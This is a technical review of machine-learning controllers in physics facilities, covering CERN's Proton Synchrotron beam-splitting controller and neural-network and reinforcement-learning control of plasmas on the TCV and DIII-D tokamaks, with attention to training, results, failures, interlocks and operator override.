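The system has three learned parts. The first is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. It takes a stack of beam profiles recorded throughout the splitting and estimates how far each setting is from its ideal value. The system uses the phase estimates to make one coarse correction.

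A reinforcement-learning policy then refines the two phases. It receives only the final lengths and intensities of the outer bunches, and can change each phase by at most 10 degrees per step. A second policy, which originally received the lengths and intensities of all three bunches, adjusts the voltage by at most 2% of its reference value per step. These limits are loose compared with the accuracy the task needs. Operators tune φ₁₄ to half a degree, one-twentieth of the largest phase step.

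All the training took place in simulation, unlike the live training at PSI. The phase policy trained for about 60,000 steps, and the PS produces test beams only every 30 to 60 seconds, so the same training on the machine would have taken three to six weeks of continuous running. The simulation also took three to four minutes per setting, so the team simulated about 60,000 combinations in advance and interpolated between them during training. These covered phase errors up to 20 degrees and voltage errors up to 5%. The team added noise and small random timing shifts to make the simulated data resemble real measurements.

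The policies received a reward of +100 for reaching the target quality. Every other step brought a penalty, which was smaller closer to the target, and leaving the simulated range brought a penalty of 5. Each policy succeeded in all 50 of its simulated trials. The phase policy needed 3.6 steps on average and the voltage policy 1.6.

On the real machine, neither the network nor the policies were reliable alone. The network's phase estimates were off by less than 0.1 degrees on average in simulation but by up to a few degrees on real beams, where its voltage estimates were also unreliable. The policies worked only if they started close to the right settings. Their designers had given them data on only the final bunches, partly to keep them from learning quirks of the simulator, but large phase errors are visible only earlier in the splitting. The network had data from those earlier stages and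 could bring the phases close enough for the policies to take over.

In one test of the combined system, the team started with phase errors of 5 and 10 degrees and a voltage 7.5% too high. The system restored an even splitting, although the voltage error was outside the range of the training data.

### From a script to a standing controller

In the first tests, in 2022, the system reached the target quality in fewer than ten steps on average and matched or beat manual tuning. From 2023, operators who noticed a problem could start it as a script, which made its corrections and then stopped.

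*Updating automatic RF triple splitting optimizations in the PS* (Wulff, 2025) lists the script's practical limits. The script had no permanent source of beam measurements, so it could not monitor the beam or start by itself, and its results were inconsistent on some beams. A new measurement system removed the first limit in 2024. The team also changed the software to optimize the average of several splittings instead of a single one.

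The new version succeeded in all its 2024 tests, six on a 36-bunch beam and 11 on a 72-bunch beam. But the 36-bunch runs took between 10 and 25 steps each, well above the 2022 average. In most of them, one splitting kept an intensity spread of about 5%, while the others ended below 3%. Wulff judged this "probably" good enough and said that only operational testing could show whether it was. The spreads were estimates from logbook plots, because nobody had saved the raw data. Plans for 2025 included logging the controller's performance in CERN's central archive.

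In March 2025 the controller began to run continuously. It was still allowed to change only two phases and one voltage, but an operator no longer had to notice a problem and start the correction.

CERN's operators had asked for this kind of gradual transition. In *OP feedback and recommendations as we move towards automation* (December 2024), Le Borgne, Cettour Cave and colleagues recommended that automation start on demand, during test sessions, so that operators could learn to trust it. They gave the PS splittings as an example. They also wanted to be able to stop or restart any automation at any time.

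They had a recent reason to insist on this. Software at the SPS continuously cancels a 50 Hz ripple that the electricity grid causes in the magnet power supplies. *Accelerators on autopilot* (Kain, 2025) reports that the software uses a form of Bayesian optimization that also models changes over time, and that it increased the transmission of ion beams by more than 15%. It also met the experiments' requirements for the 2024 proton run. These results did not show the difficulties it caused operators. Le Borgne and colleagues describe it as "far from being an optimal experience" for the operators, who could not easily stop it, restart it or undo its changes, and often had to call an expert. The calls ended only after a bug fix in October, three weeks before the end of the run.

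### The decision loop

The trained models sit on a central CERN server, and a data-processing framework connects them to the accelerator's measurements and controls, as Wulff explains in *Autonomous Optimization of Longitudinal Triple Splitting in the Proton Synchrotron*. Each time new beam measurements arrive, the software calculates one error value for the phases and another for the overall splitting. When enabled, the controller corrects the phases if the phase error is above its threshold. If only the overall error is too high, it corrects the voltage. If both are below their thresholds, it changes nothing. The result of any change appears in the measurements from the next acceleration cycle, and the loop repeats.

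The overall error is

½ × (average length deviation + average intensity deviation)

If the three bunches are equally long and have intensities of 100, 98 and 96, the software divides the intensities by the largest, giving 1, 0.98 and 0.96, and measures how far each is from the mean of 0.98. The average deviation is about 0.013, so the overall error is about 0.007. The phase error uses the same formula for the outer bunches alone. An earlier version compared the full shapes of the bunches. The team changed it partly because operators already work with intensities and lengths, so a threshold based on them is easier to interpret.

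Operators could adjust both thresholds, which came down over the first months of service. A lower threshold requires a more even beam but makes the controller adjust the hardware more often. CERN had seen this trade-off when automatically steering a beam line after the PS. Le Borgne and colleagues report that overly sensitive settings there caused many tiny corrections, while settings that were not sensitive enough caused none.

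The controller's logs record three states: acquiring, when the beam is good and the controller only monitors it; acting, when it requests a change; and disabled. Operators can enable or disable it in the software that manages CERN's accelerator settings. Handover is simple in principle because the conventional controls remain in place, so an operator can return to tuning the same three values by hand.

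### The stress test and three months of operation

To stress-test the controller, the team enabled it on a 72-bunch beam, then changed the beam's intensity and entered wrong phases and voltages. They made no corrections themselves. Each disturbance pushed the errors above their thresholds, and the controller restored the beam within a few steps.

Wulff and Lasheen also present three months of data from beams of 36 or 48 bunches that went to the LHC. Most measurements showed good quality, with variations well within the limits. When quality deteriorated, the controller restored it in fewer than ten steps, often in one.

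Months of routine service are stronger evidence than a test session, but there is no comparison with a similar period of manual tuning to show how much the beam improved. Wulff and Lasheen point out that the controller's error values were low when the spreads in intensity and length were low, but this is partly because the error values are calculated from intensities and lengths. The clearest benefit is that operators no longer had to tune the triple splitting by hand.

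The voltage policy occasionally settled on a poor voltage and stayed there, a fault that appeared only in use. Wulff and Lasheen suspect that, near the best setting, the measured bunch lengths did not match the simulation for certain beam intensities. They retrained the policy using only the bunch intensities, but do not report how often the fault occurred before or after.

### Interlocks and overrides

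Wulff and Lasheen do not discuss interlocks, report whether operators ever overrode the controller, or explain why it was disabled for parts of the three months. The step limits restrict how fast the policies can move the settings, but a series of permitted steps could still move them a long way. The penalty for leaving the simulated range applied only during training. Wulff and Lasheen mention no fixed limit on the total change during operation and no limit on the network's first correction. They also do not explain what the controller does when a measurement is missing or invalid, which the software at PSI treated as a fault.

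Hardware faults are another gap. If a cavity fails, the bunches become uneven, and a controller that measures only the bunches could try to compensate by changing correct settings. Le Borgne and colleagues report that CERN's automatic steering did try to compensate for sporadic hardware errors. They also report that automation often failed to restore the original settings once the equipment worked again, so operators had to find and restore them by hand. Le Borgne and colleagues proposed a hardware check that must pass before any automation may continue. Wulff and Lasheen do not say whether the splitting controller has such a check.

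CERN also has protection outside the controller. Huschauer (2023) explains in *Performance monitoring* that the SPS and LHC rely on hardware and software interlocks, with direct inputs from critical equipment. *Advancing Beam Quality Control in the CERN Proton Synchrotron* (Coly, Akroh and colleagues) describes a monitoring system in the PS that shows operators the splitting quality in green, yellow or red. The same system can stop beam production if a beam is too intense and narrow for a target that makes neutrons. That interlock protects the target, and the paper describes no equivalent for a badly split LHC beam. But the SPS checks bunch intensities and lengths before the beam goes to the LHC, so a bad splitting would more likely waste time than damage the collider.

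### CERN's automation program and a simpler replacement

The splitting controller is part of the Efficient Particle Accelerators project, which Kain leads and CERN's management approved in autumn 2023. According to CERN, the project grew out of a think tank that made seven recommendations on efficiency, which the team turned into nine work packages. One package aims to fill the LHC without human intervention, which requires software to schedule beams, check their quality and correct them in each accelerator. Scheduling alone takes much of the operators' time. They changed the sequence of beams about 16,700 times in 2024.

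Beeckman (2024), in *Dynamic beam scheduling and automated LHC filling*, identifies an "orchestrator" above all the machines as a missing piece. This central program would start the optimizers, restart them if conditions got worse, and hold back the beam when necessary. It would have authority over many controllers like the one in the PS. Operators already struggle to trace problems when several automatic systems run at once, and an orchestrator would make good records of the systems' actions more important.

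Elsewhere at CERN, automation is limited in other ways. At LEIR, a ring that prepares ions for the LHC, optimizers work on test cycles first, and people then copy the best settings to the operational beam. In the PS, software automatically resets certain equipment after a trip, but only a limited number of times before someone has to contact the on-call team.

A newer system restarts a beam-ejection magnet in the PS after minor faults. In *Automation in Accelerator Beam Transfer*, Ellison, Velotti and Algelly report 15 successful recoveries since the system went into service on 23 May 2026. It alerts experts and records each recovery in the operations logbook, with a link to a snapshot of the machine data. In the first week, these records revealed a recurring fault, which an expert made less frequent by adjusting the settings.

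The project also aims to cut maintenance effort by at least half wherever its tools are in use. The learned splitting controller was weak on this point because its training data assumed a fixed program of voltages, so any substantial change to that program would require new simulations and retraining. Wulff raised retraining as an open question in February 2025, a month before the controller began running continuously.

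In the March 2026 talk *Autonomous Optimization of RF Triple Splitting in the CERN PS*, Wulff, Lasheen and Beeckman report that they have replaced the learned controller with a PID-based one. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller calculates each correction from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and engineers only have to tune how strongly it responds to each. CERN already used this method for the easier double splittings. The new controller performs about as well as the learned one, and the team cites maintainability as a key criterion for systems in routine use.

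The July 2026 paper does not mention the replacement. Wulff and Lasheen say only that a simpler controller "may be preferable" and that the new measurement system may allow the settings to be separated well enough for classical methods. The PID controller probably builds partly on the learned one, whose daily use had already shown that software could use permanent measurements to correct the phases and the voltage separately.

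## A neural network takes over the magnets of the TCV tokamak

CERN's controller could check a correction on the next acceleration cycle, but a controller for a tokamak's magnets has to act within a fraction of a millisecond, because an unstable plasma can reach the wall a few milliseconds after it starts to drift. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, showed that a neural network could do this job. The team came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). Researchers have since put learned controllers on DIII-D, the American tokamak discussed in the next section.

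### Why the plasma needs constant correction

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum vessel with magnetic coils around it. It contains a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma conducts electricity, and magnetic fields hold it away from the walls. Some coils drive a current through the plasma, and others push and pull on that current to set the plasma's position and shape. TCV's vessel is 1.5 meters high and about half a meter wide. A discharge, also called a shot or pulse, lasts one or two seconds.

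Plasmas that are taller than they are wide hold their heat better, but they are unstable. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by carrying currents that attract it. The two pulls cancel halfway between the coils, but if the plasma drifts upward, the upper coils pull harder and the lower ones more weakly, so it drifts faster. The moving plasma induces currents in the metal vessel wall that push back and slow it, but those currents soon die away.

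At first the displacement grows exponentially:

z(t) = z₀ × e^(γt)

Here z₀ is the initial displacement and γ is the growth rate. The most elongated plasma in the 2022 experiment had a growth rate above 1,400 per second. Without correction, its displacement would double about every half millisecond, and a drift of 1 millimeter would reach 10 centimeters in about 3.3 milliseconds. Other machines have similar doubling times. *Praxist* (2026) gives about 1.5 milliseconds for simulated plasmas in a device modeled on MAST-U, a British tokamak. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react, so people can approve only the controller and its targets, and must do so before the discharge starts.

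If control fails, the plasma can disrupt, abruptly losing its confinement and releasing its heat and current into the surrounding structure. A disruption that begins with a vertical drift is called a vertical displacement event. Small research tokamaks can survive many disruptions, but according to *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025), the risk becomes intolerable at high current and stored energy. The paper cites a campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, where raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 megaamperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

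In conventional control, engineers calculate before a discharge the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma shape. During the discharge, separate feedback loops correct the plasma's height, radial position and current, and often another loop corrects its shape. At TCV, a coil inside the vessel handles vertical stability, according to *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026). This approach usually works well, but engineers must keep the loops from interfering with each other, and each new shape takes considerable engineering effort.

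### One network for 19 coils

Degrave and colleagues replaced these loops with a single policy. It received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements: 34 from wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 from magnetic field probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference between two of those currents. It also received the target plasma shape and current for that moment. It then output a voltage command for each of the 19 control coils. It did not control gas or heating.

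The policy issued new commands 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging took half of each 100-microsecond cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network. For the most elongated plasma, the policy could issue about five commands in the time a displacement took to double. An earlier design, described in *Digital control system for the TCV Tokamak*, called for 200,000 vertical corrections a second.

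The team trained each policy entirely in a simulator that calculates how the coil voltages change the plasma's shape and current. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days per policy. They added sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets, and varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and internal current distribution from run to run. The policy wasn't given the values of these plasma properties, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

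A second, larger network, the critic, estimated how much reward would eventually follow each command. Unlike the policy, it had a memory of earlier measurements. The critic ran only during training, so it did not have to meet the 50-microsecond limit.

### Teaching the policy where not to go

The reward measured how closely the simulated plasma matched its targets. For each target, such as the current or the position of the boundary, the software converted the error into a score between 0 and 1 and then combined the scores. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one formula for this:

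reward = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the score for one target, wᵢ is its weight, and α sets how much the worst score counts. Suppose the policy scores 0.9 for shape and 0.3 for current, with equal weights. With α = 0 the reward is the plain average, 0.6. With α = −5 it is about 0.33, so improving the shape further adds little to the reward while the current is still wrong.

The simulator also stopped a run whenever the plasma or the coils crossed a limit set by the designers, and the policy received a large negative reward. The limits covered quantities such as the coil currents and the edge safety factor, a measure of how tightly the magnetic field lines twist near the plasma's edge. Some limits kept the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly.

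The team used the same technique to avoid a hardware fault. When a coil current reversed direction and the requested voltage was too low, the power supply could get stuck at zero output. They penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to request higher voltages when it reversed a current.

When its only goal was to maintain the plasma's position and current, the policy also found a safe solution that nobody had specified. It made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Most experiments could not use this solution because researchers wanted a particular elongated shape.

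These limits influenced the network only through training, like the penalty for leaving the simulated range in CERN's splitting controller. Nothing in the finished network prevents it from outputting a command that crosses a limit.

### A discharge from start to finish

Before the discharge, the team compiled the policy and its schedule of targets into one program and checked that it always ran fast enough. The policy did not learn further on TCV, and operators could not change its targets during the discharge.

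In the basic test, TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current. At a preset time of 0.0872 seconds, the control system switched all 19 coils to the policy. Each simulated training run had started from a plasma state reconstructed from the same time in an earlier discharge, so the policy had not been trained to take over a plasma in a very different state.

The policy first steadied the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes, then raised it to 150. It stretched the plasma from 1.24 to 1.44 times as tall as it was wide and moved it 10 centimeters vertically. By about 0.55 seconds it had formed an X-point, a place where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, which guides exhaust to a chosen part of the wall. Finally, the policy returned the plasma to the shape it had at the handover and reduced the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown.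 Degrave and colleagues describe no return to the conventional controller.

A newer TCV controller makes a gentler transition and leaves more of the work to conventional software. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), a network calculates which coil currents should produce a desired plasma shape. Conventional controllers then set the voltages to reach those currents, and also keep the plasma vertically stable.

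In pulse 87970, these controllers followed preprogrammed references until 0.175 seconds. Over the next 0.025 seconds, the software blended in the references based on the network's output:

reference = (1 − s) × preprogrammed value + s × network-based value

where s rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the preprogrammed current for a coil is 2,000 amperes and the network-based value is 2,200, the reference halfway through, at 0.1875 seconds, is 2,100. The blend avoids a sudden jump in the reference if the two values differ. It also changes less than the 2022 handover did, because the same conventional controllers command the coil voltages before, during and after it.

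This division of work also reduced the computation needed for training. The network learns from separate examples of shapes and matching currents, so it doesn't need simulations of whole discharges. The later experiments used about 2.2 million examples. Training one network took about six hours on a single graphics processor. Its median error was about 18 amperes per coil, and TCV's operators consider measurement errors of a few tens of amperes acceptable.

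### Shapes achieved and a plasma lost

Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kiloamperes of the target and a boundary within 2 centimeters. The policies met both aims on average in all five single-plasma demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Average current error | Average boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test with changing shape and position | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
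| Plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D-shaped cross-section facing the other way) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

In the snowflake test, the learned controller moved the two X-points from 34 to 6.6 centimeters apart, which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall. The team also kept two separate plasmas, which they called droplets, in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds planned. They believe conventional methods could probably do this too, but with much more work than it took to change the simulated starting state and the reward for the learned controller.

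The paper reports no failed discharge, but it doesn't give the total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The 2023 follow-up by Tracey and colleagues, which aimed to make the policies more accurate and faster to train, did report a failure. In one snowflake discharge, their policy took over at 0.45 seconds and brought the X-points to 6.7 centimeters apart. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points. The plasma disrupted at 1.0278 seconds.

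Before the disruption, this policy was more accurate than the earlier one, with an average X-point error of 1.74 centimeters, compared with 3.66 in the 2022 snowflake. Because that average covers only the period before the disruption, it doesn't show whether the policy was more reliable. The error was also much larger than the 0.27 centimeters the simulator had predicted.

A simpler test, in which the policy held a steady round plasma, showed the same gap between simulation and hardware. Tracey and colleagues trained one policy with an updated version of the 2022 method and another with a reward that penalized small errors more heavily. The heavier penalty cut the boundary error from 0.35 to 0.18 centimeters in simulation but raised it from 0.70 to 0.86 centimeters on TCV. The researchers suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was close to the edge of the range they had simulated.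 Both policies still beat the original one, which had an error of 1.21 centimeters.

The faster training method transferred better to the real tokamak. The team split a long simulated discharge into three parts and assigned some of the simulators to each part. Training for the basic test then took about 10 hours instead of 40, and a policy trained this way completed the discharge on TCV without any visible problem where the parts joined.

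The 2026 controller had mixed results too. It held a heated plasma's boundary to within about 7 millimeters in two discharges. For one shape with two X-points, it balanced them better than conventional controllers. For an asymmetric version, however, it did worse than a conventional controller that continuously corrected the measured shape. The network has no such feedback, so small errors in its calculations can persist. Some early experiments also became radially unstable. The team never found the root cause, but the problem stopped when they removed the vessel wall from one of the supporting calculations.

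### What protects the machine

Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. They describe neither for their own discharges on TCV, in which the network commanded the coil voltages directly.

A separate software layer can at least keep the coils within their limits, as EPICS does for a magnet's setpoint. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026), which simulates tokamak control, includes a layer that restricts each coil's current and how fast it changes. But this kind of layer can't guarantee that the plasma stays stable, because a restricted coil may deliver less correction than the plasma needs.

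Wang, Mele and colleagues cite machine protection as a reason for separating their networks from the hardware. The networks did not account for coil current limits or mechanical loads, so the conventional layer had to enforce any such limits. The separation gives engineers a place to put these checks, which they lack when a network sets the voltages directly.

TCV also has an interlock that responds to signs of a disruption. The team had added a program to end the discharge early if too little magnetic flux remained to drive the plasma current. In pulse 87970, the program's alarm went off as planned, and the controller began to reduce the plasma's current and elongation smoothly. But the current changed so quickly that the interlock treated the change as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

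Wang, Mele and colleagues attribute this to the interaction between two systems, not to a fault in their controller. That is fair as far as plasma control goes. But the interlock was designed to treat any such rapid change as a fault, and the new program made rapid changes on purpose. The team suggests either changing the interlock's thresholds or telling the protection system about planned changes in advance. The second option would make protection depend partly on information from the controller, whereas the accelerators' protection systems act regardless of where a command came from.

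The incident also shows how a tokamak differs from an accelerator, where the protection system can usually end the immediate danger by cutting off the beam. A tokamak plasma needs active control until its current and energy are low, so disabling the hardware too early can cause the event the interlock is meant to detect.

Other TCV software is meant to steer the plasma away from conditions that would trigger an interlock. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes a supervisor that measures how close the plasma is to its density limit. In normal operation, it used 0.65 megawatts of heating while the gas supply increased. Near the limit, it held the gas supply constant and raised the heating to as much as 1.3 megawatts. *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* (Galperti, Felici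 and colleagues, 2024) also lists supervision and disruption avoidance among the system's functions. The papers on the two network controllers do not report whether these functions were active during their discharges.

### Predicting a safe ending in advance

Operators cannot safely switch off a large plasma abruptly, so they ramp it down, reducing its current and energy in a controlled way. This is difficult because the plasma approaches several stability limits at once. For example, if the current falls too fast, the density can become too high for the remaining current. Most of the disruptions in the JET campaign happened during ramp-down.

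Wang, Pau and colleagues used machine learning to plan ramp-downs before the discharge. They trained a model on 311 TCV pulses, only five of which came close to the high-performance conditions they wanted to study. To manage with so little data, they built the model around known physics. It calculates the stored energy, for instance, from

change in energy per second = heating − radiation − stored energy / confinement time

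where the confinement time describes how long the plasma holds its heat. Neural networks estimate the parts that are hard to calculate, but one that corrects the confinement time can change it by no more than 25%. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second.

Reinforcement learning then searched for a plan that would quickly bring the current down to 40 kiloamperes and the stored energy to 0.5 kilojoules. The search varied the starting conditions and the plasma's behavior, and penalized plans that had more than a 5% chance of crossing a stability limit. It produced a schedule for the current, shape and heating, which researchers programmed into TCV by hand and the usual control system carried out. The researchers could therefore examine the entire plan beforehand, which is impossible for the commands of a live policy.

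Without this optimization, two discharges had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. The first optimized plan reached its goal, but old software controlled the plasma's shape poorly, and the team used two more discharges to fix the problem. The next discharge ended in a vertical displacement event. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had raised the growth rate of the vertical instability about tenfold. After the team added such errors to the simulations, a discharge with similar errors stayed stable, and five high-performance discharges in a row ended at low current and energy.

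The last two of these were the hardest test. The team raised the plasma current by about 20%, from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, in conditions for which TCV had no ramp-down data. Before running the experiment, they predicted a range of likely values for the stored energy, density and other quantities. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers could not adjust the model to match the result.

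Both attempts ended safely, but one supports the model more than the other. In the first, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range, although errors in the plasma's shape made some predictions less accurate. In the second, part of the heating failed, which the model had not foreseen, and the plasma already had an instability that the model did not include. The measurements moved further from the predictions, but the researchers write that "fortunately" this was not enough to cause a disruption.

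The experiment had only nine discharges, and Wang, Pau and colleagues urge caution about the statistics. They propose adding more kinds of failure to the simulations, and possibly adjusting the plan during the discharge or preparing a library of alternative plans. They also note that the optimized plans were fairly simple, so a human expert with access to the same fast simulator might have found similar ones.

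## Learned controllers inside the DIII-D plasma control system

DIII-D, a tokamak that General Atomics operates in San Diego, is the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. Researchers from Princeton University, Carnegie Mellon University and Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, have used learned controllers on it to avoid instabilities, shape the plasma, and control the plasma's rotation and temperature. Discharges typically last four or five seconds and groups compete for time on the tokamak, so most of these controllers have had only a handful of trials.

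### From a trained network to a command

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a shared framework that saves each project from building its own connection to the plasma control system. The paper divides the system's software into three levels. Level 1 deals with the hardware, for example by calculating the supply voltage needed for a desired coil current. Level 2 turns a request for total heating power into on-off patterns for individual heating beams, and can reject a request that exceeds its configured limits. Level 3 determines what to request to reach the experiment's goal. PACMAN works at Level 3, so its models do not set magnet coil voltages.

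Developers train a model outside the control system and convert it to C code, usually with a tool called keras2c. The code then runs as a function inside PACMAN. The generated file cannot exceed about 3 megabytes, which limits the size of the network. One type of model keeps its weights in separate matrices that researchers load through the control system's interface, so they can switch models during an experiment.

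PACMAN runs four blocks in every cycle. In a controller that prevents an instability by re-aiming the microwaves that heat the plasma, the input block collects the latest measurements and marks any that are invalid. The model block then estimates the probability of an instability. The controller block compares this probability with preset thresholds, redirecting the first microwave source to the vulnerable region above 10%, the second above 20%, and so on, so an estimate of 25% redirects two sources. The output block checks the request against its limits and passes it to Level 2, which finds the right mirror angles.

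A model can receive the plasma's shape and current, the state of the heating systems, and profiles of temperature, density and rotation, which show how these quantities vary from the core to the edge. It can also receive rapid fluctuation signals. Controllers can command the power and torque of the neutral beams, which fire fast atoms into the plasma to heat and spin it. They can also command microwave power and aim, gas valves, shape targets, and coils that adjust the three-dimensional field. Each project uses only some of these:

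| PACMAN application | What it may command | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning pressure controller | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
| Tearing-instability controller | Microwave mirror angle | 0.6 ms |
| Predictor of bursts at the plasma edge | Nothing; it informs another controller | 0.2 ms |
| Controller for waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
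| Profile controller | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms |

### Competing requests and missing data

Three of these five controllers can command beam power, and PACMAN can run several controllers at once. The controllers can't communicate with each other, so the output block reconciles their requests. If two requests conflict, it sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive and suggest that one controller could instead set a base level of beam power while another makes small corrections. Researchers could also enable different controllers for different phases of the discharge.

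PACMAN responds to bad data in a similar way. It checks, for example, whether a temperature is above zero, whether the latest measurement is too old, and whether the calculation of the plasma's shape has converged. If an essential input fails, the model normally doesn't run and its controller sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues chose this rule to protect the machine, but acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest adding a prepared ramp-down as the default. The TCV supervisor in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* already has sets of control tasks for normal operation, recovery and a soft shutdown, and switches between them according to the danger.

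Before sending any command, PACMAN clamps beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and the currents in the three-dimensional field coils to fixed ranges. Many of the same limits also exist at lower levels. The controller for fast-particle waves is also limited in how quickly it can change the beam power. These limits are all implemented in software, and they restrict what a controller requests without predicting how the plasma will respond.

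### Avoiding tearing instabilities

An earlier experiment showed how such a limit can cause a failure. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) wanted to keep the plasma's pressure high without causing a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. These instabilities waste energy and often lead to disruptions.

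Their policy set the total beam power and the plasma's upper triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped its top half is. Conventional software calculated the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams. It also kept other conditions close to those planned for ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France.

The team trained the policy on a neural network that had learned from past DIII-D discharges to predict the plasma 25 milliseconds ahead. One of its outputs was "tearability", a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of an instability. The reward was

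pressure, if tearability < k

k − tearability, otherwise

Here k is the highest acceptable tearability, and pressure is normalized. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, a tearability of 0.4 gives a reward of 2.3, while a tearability of 0.6 gives −0.1. The policy therefore learns to prioritize keeping tearability below k over raising the pressure.

In discharge 193273, a conventional controller held the pressure at 2.3 until a tearing instability appeared at 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. A policy trained with k = 0.5 kept discharge 193280 stable until the planned end of the flat-top, the phase in which the plasma current is held steady. With k = 0.7, the plasma also lasted until then, but tearability stayed near 0.7 from 3.5 seconds onward.

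The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, failed. In discharge 193277 it kept tearability below 0.2 for five seconds, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The prediction model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the policy's command to reduce the beam power had no effect because the power was already at a preset minimum, meant to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Seo and colleagues blame the failure on this minimum, which had not been included in training. PACMAN's clamps could cause the same problem for any policy trained without them.

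A second controlled discharge, 193282, disrupted after the system lost control of the plasma current, which Seo and colleagues say was not directly related to the policy. Tearability briefly exceeded the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but too little current remained to sustain the plasma. The team presents this as evidence of robustness, but it is more evidence about controlling tearability, which is the prediction model's own estimate, than about sustaining a plasma. The Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) reports that the controller maintained stability and mentions neither disruption.

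*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a later controller that had less freedom. It could aim the microwaves but could not change the beams or the plasma's shape. Its model was trained on 6,050 discharges, of which 1,476 contained tearing instabilities. When the model predicted a tearing instability, the controller aimed the microwaves at the region where it would form.

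The team reports an 82% success rate for the model's predictions, which were right in nine of 11 discharges. The two wrong predictions were at lower plasma current, where a different instability triggered the tearing. The model could not recognize this because the team had excluded magnetic fluctuation signals from its inputs. They had used those signals to label the training data and did not want the model to rely on them. The active controller prevented tearing in three discharges, 199605 to 199607, under conditions that had been unstable without it.

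### Shaping the plasma from raw measurements

Next Step Fusion's controllers act at a much lower level than PACMAN. DIII-D's standard shape controller first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements and then corrects errors in its shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced both steps with a single policy, as Degrave and colleagues had done at TCV. The policy maps the measurements directly to commands for 18 shaping coils. Every 250 microseconds, it outputs a number from −10 to 10 for each coil, which sets the coil's voltage between 0 and 100% of what the power supply can provide.

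The team tested the policy by having it take over late in a discharge, to avoid disturbing other groups' experiments. A separate controller, which corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second, could stay on as a backup. In discharge 201382 the policy had control for 3 seconds, although its simulated training runs had lasted at most 1 second. The team switched off the fast vertical controller 3 seconds into the discharge, and control was no worse for the rest of the discharge.

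The plasma behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. Its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall than intended, partly because the pressure was higher than in the reference case. The policy also produced 15% less total coil current. For a second session, the team trained new policies with measured temperature and density profiles. These policies held the boundary to within 1.5 centimeters and the plasma's center to within 1 centimeter overall. The X-point was still off by about 4 centimeters vertically, compared with 0.4 centimeters horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

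These policies relied on a fixed set of working sensors. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to cope with sensor failures. In each simulated run, every magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being unavailable, and they replaced the signals of unavailable sensors with average values. The policy's inputs did not indicate which sensors were missing.

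With 33 of the 114 sensors missing, as on the real machine, policies trained at a 30% sensor failure rate had an average shape error of 4.1 centimeters. A policy trained specifically for those 33 missing sensors had an average error of 3.4 centimeters. Policies trained at a 10% failure rate had larger shape errors than those trained at 30%, and policies trained at 50% or 70% lost the X-point configuration for some target shapes.

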